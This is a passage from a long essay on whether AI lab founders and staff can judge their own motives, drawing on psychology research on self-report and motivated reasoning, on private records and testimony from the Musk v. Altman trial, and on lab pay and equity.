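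Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Even when their later remarks are counted, they detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some participants praised features that only the wrong face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so their original preference still had some influence. The team called the effect choice blindness.

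These people may have noticed the swaps but been too polite to object. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) offers strong evidence for politeness. In its main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in eight of 30 rounds while a camera measured their pupils. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but correctly picked out 84 per cent once they knew about the trick. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they let pass, which suggests surprise. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

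In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). But in a Lund University thesis, Vogel found that people accepted some false feedback even after being told to look out for it. Choice blindness probably combines real failures to notice with reluctance to speak up, in proportions that depend on the set-up.

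The politeness explanation casts less doubt on people's self-knowledge, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on interviews. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had invented reasons for a picture they knew they had not chosen, because the situation seemed to require it. An employee explaining a company's decision to a journalist is in a similar position.

### What careful interviewing can recover

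The best evidence in favour of self-report comes from *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), in which a French team repeated the card trick with a different kind of questioning. Thirty management and engineering students each made 15 choices and had to explain six of them, three of which involved a swap. For five of the six, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original study. For the other, which was a swapped choice, he left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for between 17 and 45 minutes. He asked the student to go back to the moment of choosing and describe what happened step by step, but never asked why. Students caught the swap in 80 per cent of cases with this interview and 33 per cent without it.

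The interviewer knew which photographs he had swapped, so he could have given something away. The team replied that he never suggested anything about the faces and that others can check this in the recordings, so the risk is small but not zero. A bigger limitation is that the interviews don't show whether students would have detected a hidden influence, like the position of the stockings. The students had rehearsed their choice in detail before they saw the wrong face, which made it easier to recognise the mistake, and they could describe how they had decided, for example by looking at the whole face and then at the mouth.

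Jasmine Sun asked lab researchers why they were building AI, and the French team would expect that question to bring out justifications. Asking someone to recount one particular meeting step by step should reveal more of what happened there.

People may also know more about their less admirable attitudes than psychologists once thought. An implicit association test measures how quickly someone links a social group with good or bad words, and researchers long presented it as revealing attitudes people didn't know they had. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn) combined 17 repetitions of a study that asked people to predict their own test results, and people accurately predicted the pattern of their results in all 17. The original author ran or closely supervised all of them, so independent repetitions would strengthen the evidence.

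### Learning which side you are on

Participants in the stocking and photograph studies had little at stake. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied how having a stake affects judgement, which is closer to the situation of someone whose career depends on an AI lab. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), they gave both members of each pair the same file on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment while their legal fees mounted. If they failed, a judge's decision, based on the same file, would apply.

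Before bargaining, each participant estimated the judge's award and earned a bonus for getting close, so they had nothing to gain from wishful thinking. All the pairs had the same facts and the same roles, and differed only in whether they learned their roles before or after reading the file. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the others.

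*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed this and related work and traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. People give more weight to the facts that help them, but they don't usually invent facts. The review also reported the bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As before, fewer pairs settled when people knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the old and new data, assigned most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. The researchers still considered their replication a success, and found that one-sided weighing of the legal arguments fully explained the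 drop in settlements. The direction of the bias is therefore more reliable than the size first reported.

The same research group reduced the bias by having people list the weak points in their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the lawsuit to 98 business students in Chicago and Pennsylvania. In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students first read a short warning that disputants overlook the weak points in their own case, and had to list theirs. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The average gap between the two sides' estimates of the award was under $5,000 with the exercise and about $22,000 without it. The groups were small, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast with an earlier attempt, in which simply telling people about the bias had no effect. Those people expected the bias in their opponent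 and seemed to think that they were immune.

### Why people come to believe what suits them

In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of earlier experiments. She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for facts that support it, build a case from them, and examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. Because each step feels like ordinary reasoning, they believe they are being objective. In one of her own experiments, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Men, who were not at risk of the disease, showed no such difference.

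Kunda also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough evidence to make it seem reasonable to a neutral observer. In a study she cited, students who learned that outgoing people did better in life came to see themselves as more outgoing, but those who had started out shy still rated themselves as less outgoing than the others did. This limit matters for AI because the evidence is so loose. Respected researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so people can find good arguments for continuing to build or for stopping, whichever they want.

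In *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (2004), Don Moore and George Loewenstein applied similar ideas to professional life. They argued that self-interest works quickly and often unconsciously, whereas a sense of duty to others takes thought. An auditor who depends on a client's fees may therefore see the accounts in a favourable light before any question of honesty arises. If so, a company can't solve a conflict of interest by hiring honest people. Moore and Loewenstein supported their theory with other people's findings. Later experiments have disagreed about whether people's first impulse is selfish, so the claim that self-interest works quickly is less secure than the claim that having a stake in a decision biases people's judgment.

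In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people persuade others. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness or the effort of keeping two stories straight. People who believe their own false story don't have this problem, and others punish them less if the truth comes out.

The evolutionary explanation can't be tested directly, but it predicts that people who have to persuade others will first persuade themselves. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested this prediction in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) at international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters became more confident in their assigned side and shifted their factual beliefs towards it. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted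 after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Lab founders spend years persuading investors, recruits and officials, and unlike the debaters, they chose their side.

### Executives are not shoppers

These experiments tested shoppers, students and debaters. The people who run AI labs make decisions over months, write memos about them, argue about them with colleagues and revisit them, so they ought to report their motives more accurately than someone who glances at four pairs of stockings. They would also notice if someone swapped their choice for a different one. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the influences on them were noticeable and plausible, as the main considerations in these decisions are. When a founder says he wanted to cure disease or stay ahead of Google, he probably did want that.

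Experience and argument offer only limited protection against self-serving judgement. Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would cure it, because a lawyer who loses in court can blame the judge. Lab leaders get even less feedback. If they decide a risk is acceptable and nothing terrible happens, they can't tell whether they judged well or were lucky. Arguing with colleagues helps when they want different things, but a lab's leaders usually share the same company and rivals. Even the Pennsylvania negotiators, who argued with real opponents, still had a biased sense of fairness.

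People also underestimate how much the people around them affect what they do. Nisbett and Wilson described experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that someone who hears a stranger in distress is less likely to help if others can hear it too. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the others had influenced them, and participants kept saying no. Similarly, a researcher who is alarmed by a test result, but whose colleagues carry on working, may put the alarm down to inexperience and never notice that the colleagues' behavior was what reassured them. This extrapolates from emergencies to offices, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the emergency being brief.

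Founders may also misremember their motives, because they often explain their decisions years later, after telling the story many times. The students who misremembered their opinions did so after only a week. Records written at the time, such as the private journal of OpenAI's Greg Brockman, are therefore less prone to this problem than later interviews.

Insiders are likely to know what they are trying to achieve, but they are much less reliable on estimates that have to come out a certain way for their work to continue, such as how dangerous the next model is or how reckless their competitors are. The "better us" argument depends on such an estimate, because it requires a lab's leaders to judge themselves more careful than their rivals.

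### A charge of bias can't settle an argument

Having a motive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a forum post, describes a fictional manager called Alan whose AI project will pay for his wife's dream house and his daughter's university. He avoids thinking about human extinction because it threatens those plans. Alan is a believable character, but his plans have no bearing on whether AI will cause extinction. The post acknowledges that there are rational arguments for dismissing the danger, but does not discuss them.

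A stake in the outcome reduces how much others can learn from a person's opinion. Suppose an executive whose lab can manage the risks has a 95 per cent chance of saying that it can, and an executive whose lab can't has a 90 per cent chance of saying the same. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab can manage the risks should then raise that only to 51 per cent, since 95 ÷ (95 + 90) is about 0.51. The listener learns almost nothing from the reassurance, but it isn't evidence of danger either. If the executive instead admits that the lab can't manage the risks, the listener should put the chance that this is true at 67 per cent, since 10 ÷ (10 + 5) is about 0.67. To learn more, the listener has to examine the executive's arguments and test results, whose quality doesn't depend on who presents them.

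The same reasoning applies to critics who are paid to warn. A researcher at a non-profit that campaigns against advanced AI depends on donors who share the fear. An author who has predicted disaster for 20 years would find it painful to announce that the danger had passed. Many such critics reply, often correctly, that they could earn far more at a lab. That is good evidence that money doesn't explain their views, but it doesn't rule out pride, loyalty to friends or the satisfaction of having seen the danger first. Kunda's account doesn't require the motive to be financial.

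A founder who may become a billionaire has a bigger financial interest than a campaigner on a salary, and outsiders should discount the founder's reassurances accordingly. But people also notice bias more readily in their opponents than in themselves. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that academics doubted AI could automate research because they feared for their funding. Academics could say that lab staff believe it can because their funding depends on it. Each may be right about the other, as the bargainers were when they expected bias only in their opponent. Onlookers have no special insight either. Nisbett and Wilson found that their own predictions, as researchers, about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' explanations.

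### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

A rationalisation is a reason that someone finds after reaching a conclusion, and it can still be a good argument. A change in circumstances can expose it. If a lab is hurrying because a particular rival is dangerous, it should slow down when that rival falls behind. If its leaders then conclude that a different rival is just as dangerous, the first one was probably not the reason. One substitution is weak evidence, since new rivals do appear, but a third or fourth should raise suspicion.

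A person who held a belief before it became profitable can't have adopted it for the profit, though the profit may have discouraged second thoughts. It also helps to ask whether people would accept their own argument from a competitor. If it would seem self-serving coming from the competitor, they should be able to point to a difference between the two cases that a neutral person would recognise.

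The most useful sign is whether someone will say in advance what would change their mind. People with a motive to reach a conclusion reinterpret evidence as it arrives, which is harder once they have committed in writing to what it would mean. The commitment has to name a specific event that could plausibly happen soon. If a lab promises only to "stop if the risks become unacceptable," the same people, in the same frame of mind, decide what is unacceptable. Others could hold the lab to a promise such as "We will delay release if the model deceives its testers in more than one trial in a hundred." The lab could still choose a threshold it never expects to reach, so the threshold needs as much scrutiny as the promise.

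Insiders can test themselves by listing the weaknesses in their own case, which has the best experimental support of any of these tests. The business students who did this made much less biased estimates, while people who only learned about the bias did not improve. The exercise took one paragraph of instructions and a blank space to write in. A lab's leaders could do the same before each release by writing down the best case against it before anyone argues for it.

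## What do private records show about ambition, control and money?

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made public the largest collection of private records from any AI lab. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused the others of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The records include emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal from 2017, when the founders were arguing over whether OpenAI should stay a non-profit and who would control it if it did not. They wrote about money, power and the danger of AI in the same weeks, and sometimes in the same paragraph, so a short quotation can make any of them look much better or worse than the full record.

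### Why the founders wanted a company

Altman's private reason for starting a lab was the same "better us" argument that he and Musk later made in public. In the first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sent in May 2015, about seven months before OpenAI's launch, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email was private, but Altman may already have wanted Musk's support.

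They settled on a non-profit, but Musk had doubts from the start. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published that email, among many others, to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself.

By mid-2017 OpenAI, a non-profit, could not see how to pay for its computing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led much of the research, told Musk in June that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In July he estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk's donations to OpenAI came to about $38 million, less than half of one per cent of $10 billion.

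Musk was moving towards a for-profit too, and at this stage nobody was hiding a plan for one from him. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on 13 July, Musk said that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be right now. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and at some point a government project. In August OpenAI's software beat leading human players at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

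### Who would control it

Control of the new company mattered for safety as well as money. When Altman and Musk were designing the non-profit, Altman proposed requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Whoever controlled the board of a successor company could expect to make that decision.

Musk asked for a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. Shivon Zilis, who acted as his go-between with OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly immovable on a stake of 50 to 60 per cent. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11 per cent each for themselves, according to a courtroom report by Local News Matters.

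In an email of 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with. He added that if all the other directors they had chosen were against them, "we should probably lose". However, Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying that his control would end, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

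A week later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", on behalf of himself and Brockman. All the founders feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might end up with an AI dictatorship, and Sutskever and Brockman argued that Musk's terms would let him become a dictator too if he chose to. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI and that he hated being a chief executive, but he had also insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge.

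Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as blunt with Altman. They wrote that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

In the same email, they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough. This is stronger evidence about money than anything in Brockman's journal, because two people made the admission together, at the time, to the partners they were bargaining with. But the admission was also tactful in an email that accused both partners of hiding something, so they may have overstated it.

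Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

### Two entries in Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote the best-known entry while deciding how to answer Musk. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) quotes it. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote, and he asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Accepting Musk's terms, he wrote, would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Within a few lines he had considered who should lead the project and his own fortune. A billion dollars was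 plausible, because with 11 per cent of the shares, and leaving aside later investors, he would have reached it once the company was worth about $9 billion.

Reports disagree on when Brockman wrote the entry, and the date affects what it shows. Local News Matters places it in August 2017, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *'He wanted to be CEO'*, places it in September. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that it came days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. If he wrote it in August, he would have been working out his share of a for-profit that Musk also wanted, but in late September he would have been thinking about a billion dollars just after reassuring a donor.

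The moral doubts appear in an entry of 6 November. By then Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit. Zilis had passed on his terms: two more board seats for him, and promises not to quit for some time or recruit staff away. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk would "correctly" be able to say they had not been honest with him. Brockman thought it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him.

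After these lines appeared in a court filing, OpenAI published *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026), which accused Musk of cherry-picking and printed longer extracts. The context makes Brockman's worst-sounding line less damaging. He was explaining to himself why he should not make Musk a promise he might break, which is close to the opposite of lying, though The Next Web reported that he had described his public commitment to the non-profit as a lie. The "morally bankrupt" passage also concerns something he had not done and thought he shouldn't do.

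Musk's lawyers had also trimmed a quotation, quoting him as insisting that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. The notes of that September 2017 call show him asking how to move from a non-profit to something philanthropic that was also a company, without losing the "moral high ground".

Other lines in the journal look no better in context. Brockman wrote that Musk would be correct to complain of dishonesty, so he at least suspected himself of it. OpenAI replied that nobody lied to Musk, because Brockman and Sutskever never told him that they had accepted his terms. But they could have misled him in other ways. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the non-profit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited it alongside the journal when she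 sent the case to trial. Both sides quoted the journal selectively. Tom's Hardware noticed that OpenAI's reply left out the entry about $1 billion.

Later events don't fully fit either side's account. OpenAI stayed a non-profit for more than a year and looked for donations. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that there was some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", but that they should try their best to remain a non-profit. Musk, who had decided that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, resigned the next month. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which the non-profit controlled and which capped investors' returns. Musk saw the announcement in advance, and OpenAI says his only request was to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

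Sixteen months after Brockman wrote that it would be morally bankrupt to convert OpenAI without Musk, he took part in something similar. Whether it was the same act depends on whether Musk's departure ended the others' obligations to him. OpenAI says that when Musk left, he encouraged them to find their own way of raising billions, and that he later turned down shares. Musk says they deceived him. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of it.

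### Thirty billion dollars

Testifying on 4 May 2026, Brockman confirmed that he had put no money into OpenAI and that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5 per cent of a company worth $852 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about the journal. According to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*, Brockman said that he had been facing "a fork in the road". The founders could accept Musk's terms, or they could reject them, in which case Musk would leave to build his own lab and they would build theirs. He had thought that if he could reach a billion dollars he would feel "good" and would not care which path they took. Molo asked why, in that case, he had not given the other $29 billion to the non-profit. Brockman talked about the "blood, sweat and tears" that had gone into the company since Musk left, and the judge remarked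 that he "hasn't really answered the question".

Brockman's account fits the entry fairly well, because the entry compares Musk's terms with the alternative. But it also shows that his own wealth was part of the comparison. Before the trial, he testified that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). In front of the jury he was firmer, saying that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

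It is hard to tell from Brockman's fortune how much the prospect of it motivated him. He testified that the board granted him the stake in 2018, years before ChatGPT, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would ever make money, and that he took no part in the vote, the Daily Tribune (2026) reported. He could not have been working in 2018 for a valuation that came in 2026. On the other hand, $30 billion is thirty times the sum he said would have satisfied him, and he agreed in court that he had not given the rest away. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) adds that he said he had asked Altman how to go about donating and was waiting to hear back. His keeping the fortune is better evidence of what he is willing to give up now than of what he wanted nine years earlier.

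The founders' early pledges are slightly more informative, since they were promises of the founders' own money. In 2015 Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation, writing that Altman was giving $10 million and that he was giving $100,000 himself. Brockman never paid, although he denied in court that he had lied. Altman told the jury that he gave $3.75 million, and later passed on shares worth a multiple of that to early employees. Musk initially pledged $1 billion and gave about $38 million. All three gave less than the pledges that helped OpenAI recruit people and raise money, and Musk gave by far the most.

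### The same questions for Musk

Musk presented himself in court as a donor whose charity had been stolen, but records from 2017 show that he also wanted to run it. OpenAI says he told them he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he wanted full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past. Altman testified that when the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". These accounts come from the people he was suing, but Musk himself wrote the September email in which he claimed initial control. After the negotiations failed, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company.

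Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune that Musk wanted the lab as a "private fiefdom". Khosla was not privy to the discussions and advised his interviewer to treat his view with some skepticism. He had also invested $50 million in OpenAI when it was worth $1 billion, so Musk's lawsuit threatened his financial interests too.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI says xAI was founded that same month, and Musk launched it publicly in July. Both actions are consistent with a sincere belief in the "better us" argument, but also with only wanting competitors to pause while he caught up. At the trial Musk acknowledged that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, The Next Web reported.

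The lawsuit raises the same problem. Musk asked for more than $130 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm rather than to him. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit conversion, which would have badly weakened a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, attributed the case to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. OpenAI's side also alleged that Musk texted Brockman about a settlement a few days before the trial. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. The judge did not let the jury hear about the message, saying the defence should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

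Musk's expert witness, the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified that the huge rewards for building AGI first could lead developers to put safety second. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Their role was advisory, but the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims.

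That left the main accusations undecided. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular purpose, or whether OpenAI's leaders had broken it. In March 2025 the judge had called the first question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. They also didn't rule on whether Brockman and Altman had lied to Musk, because his lawyers had dropped the fraud claim and 23 others just before the trial.

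Both sides then overstated the result. Savitt told reporters the jurors had decided that the lawsuit was an "after-the-fact contrivance". Musk wrote that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", that the court had ruled on a "calendar technicality", and that he would appeal. The finding has no bearing on why Brockman wanted a billion dollars, but it fits OpenAI's argument that Musk had long known what the company was becoming, since a claim usually expires only some time after the person could have known about it.

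### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The trial also reopened the question of why OpenAI's board had fired Altman. On 17 November 2023 the directors removed him as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned five days after the firing. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

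Their complaint was mainly about honesty. At the trial, former directors described a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". One of them, Helen Toner, had given examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

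Sutskever, who was also a director, testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. In a memo to other directors, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He later acknowledged relying heavily on what Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told him. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. But within days of the vote, Sutskever signed the employees' letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have decided that the company would not survive without him.

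OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the removal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their rights, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish a full report. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes later reporting that some board members said questions about the report's integrity could create "a need for another investigation".

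The review doesn't prove that the crisis had nothing to do with safety, though OpenAI's defenders often cite it as proof. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of those five days, also said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. His statement is compatible with Toner's account. She said that the directors couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, including about safety procedures, not that they had found a dangerous model. A board in that position can't judge whether a release is safe, even if every release so far has been safe.

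Altman has accepted some criticism of his manner but not the charge of dishonesty. After the review he said he should have handled his dispute with one former director with "more grace and care". At the trial Molo began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." When Molo said that people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that." The number of former colleagues who have made the complaint is significant, as is the fact that they include people who worked closely with him in different roles. But their accounts are not fully independent, because they talked to one another beforehand, as Sutskever's memo shows.

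### Control, credit and self-trust

Critics often say that ego drives AI founders. "Ego" can mean at least three different desires or beliefs, and the records make it possible to look for each separately.

A person who wants control will resist arrangements that let others overrule him. Musk's conduct in 2017 fits this best. He stopped the negotiations when the others questioned his control, although the plan in his email would have reduced it over time. The evidence on Altman is mixed. According to Sutskever and Brockman, he stood firm against Musk in 2017 on the long-term control of AGI while they were ready to ignore the question. He told the jury that the founders didn't think AGI could be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". He also worked under a board that could dismiss him, but when it did, it could not keep him out, and its former members say he had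 resisted their oversight all along. Reporting quoted by thezvi describes a private deal in 2017 in which Brockman and Sutskever would let him have the title of chief executive and he agreed to resign in certain circumstances. If that is right, his partners saw a need for a check on him six years before the board dismissed him.

Wanting credit is different from wanting control, since someone could give up control and still insist on recognition. In November 2017 Musk challenged the others to raise the money themselves, and Brockman wrote in his journal that succeeding would show Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at". The note was about funding a project to benefit humanity, but it also expresses a wish to win. Musk told the others in January 2018 that he would not accept the perception of his influence and time not matching the reality. At the trial he and Brockman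 still gave competing accounts of who had persuaded Sutskever to leave Google in 2015, although Brockman had given Musk some of the credit in his deposition. But Brockman's notes also record Musk offering to give other people any fancy title and to reduce his own if it helped with fundraising.

People can believe they are unusually trustworthy without wanting power or fame. Asking whether they would accept their own argument from a competitor can reveal this belief. Musk thought it dangerous for Hassabis to control AGI but did not see the same danger in the terms he himself proposed. Sutskever and Brockman came closer to passing this test. They wrote that they had been careless about the question because it seemed "so hubristic" to plan for success, and they said they were willing to be "easily firable". However, they made that offer to keep working with Musk, and nobody took it up. Altman's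 answer to Molo shows very little, because almost any witness whose honesty was under attack would have given it.

These differences matter for safety decisions because a rule that restrains one kind of ego may not restrain another. An independent board can check a leader who wants control, if it can survive using its power. It will do less to restrain a leader who wants to be first, since he may persuade the board that being first is the mission. A leader who trusts himself too much may see no reason to tell the board everything, so it won't know what it needs to check.

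### What a diary can prove

Brockman's journal shows that he thought about becoming very rich while he was deciding OpenAI's future, and that he recognised it would be wrong to convert the company without Musk, at least under the conditions of November 2017.

Private records can't show which consideration decided a person's choice. People use journals to try out ideas that they later reject, and they may write down what troubles them and leave out what they take for granted. Brockman, for example, had little need to keep writing that he wanted to build AGI. Comparing the number of lines about money with the number about the mission would therefore be worthless as a measure of motive. People also often misjudge what influences them, so even a sincere private entry such as "I am doing this for the money" would be the writer's theory about himself.

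Not all the views in Brockman's journal are his own. Much of the 6 November entry consists of notes on what Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Zilis had said, and the complaint that OpenAI's famous supporters had given nothing is Musk's. Brockman was also the only main figure whose journal the jury saw. Altman and Musk may have had equally unflattering thoughts, but the public has only their emails and testimony. The record therefore makes Brockman look like the most mercenary of the three, although he examined himself the most.

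Private writing is most useful when it contains a reason the writer would be unlikely to give in public. In October 2022 Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI should soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3, its 2020 language model, that people could run on their own computers. Companies usually present such releases as a way to benefit researchers and the public. Altman told the directors that it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduced the email after it came out in the lawsuit. The email does not rule out a concern for safety, since fewer rival releases might also be safer. But Altman was writing to the board of a non-profit with a duty to humanity, and he evidently expected the directors to see limiting competitors' funding as a reason to support the plan.

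Such evidence may become rarer, because executives at other labs have now seen a lawyer read a founder's journal aloud to a jury and have good reason to put less in writing.

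## How do pay, equity and hiring shape what insiders believe?

Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion, is exceptional, but thousands of ordinary lab employees now own shares worth millions of dollars. Those shares give them a reason to want their company to grow, and perhaps to believe that its growth is safe. But if lab staff are more confident about AI than experts elsewhere, the shares may not be the cause, because confident people may have been more likely to apply and worried people more likely to leave.

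### Salaries, shares and vesting

Salaries at the leading labs are high, but the shares are usually worth more. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, according to Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). OpenAI pays over $200,000 to start in many jobs, and its stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). Google's average stock award before it went public was about $250,000 in today's money.

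Employees receive equity mainly as restricted stock units or stock options. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share at a later date. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed on the day of the grant, so it gains value as the share price rises. Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The company sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026.

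Equity usually vests in stages over about four years, and employees who leave forfeit whatever has not vested. There is often a wait before any equity vests. At Anthropic the wait is six months, Mint reported, so Jacob Coxon, who resigned after four months, left with no shares. OpenAI has ended a similar wait, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, so a recruit with early doubts can leave with some equity.

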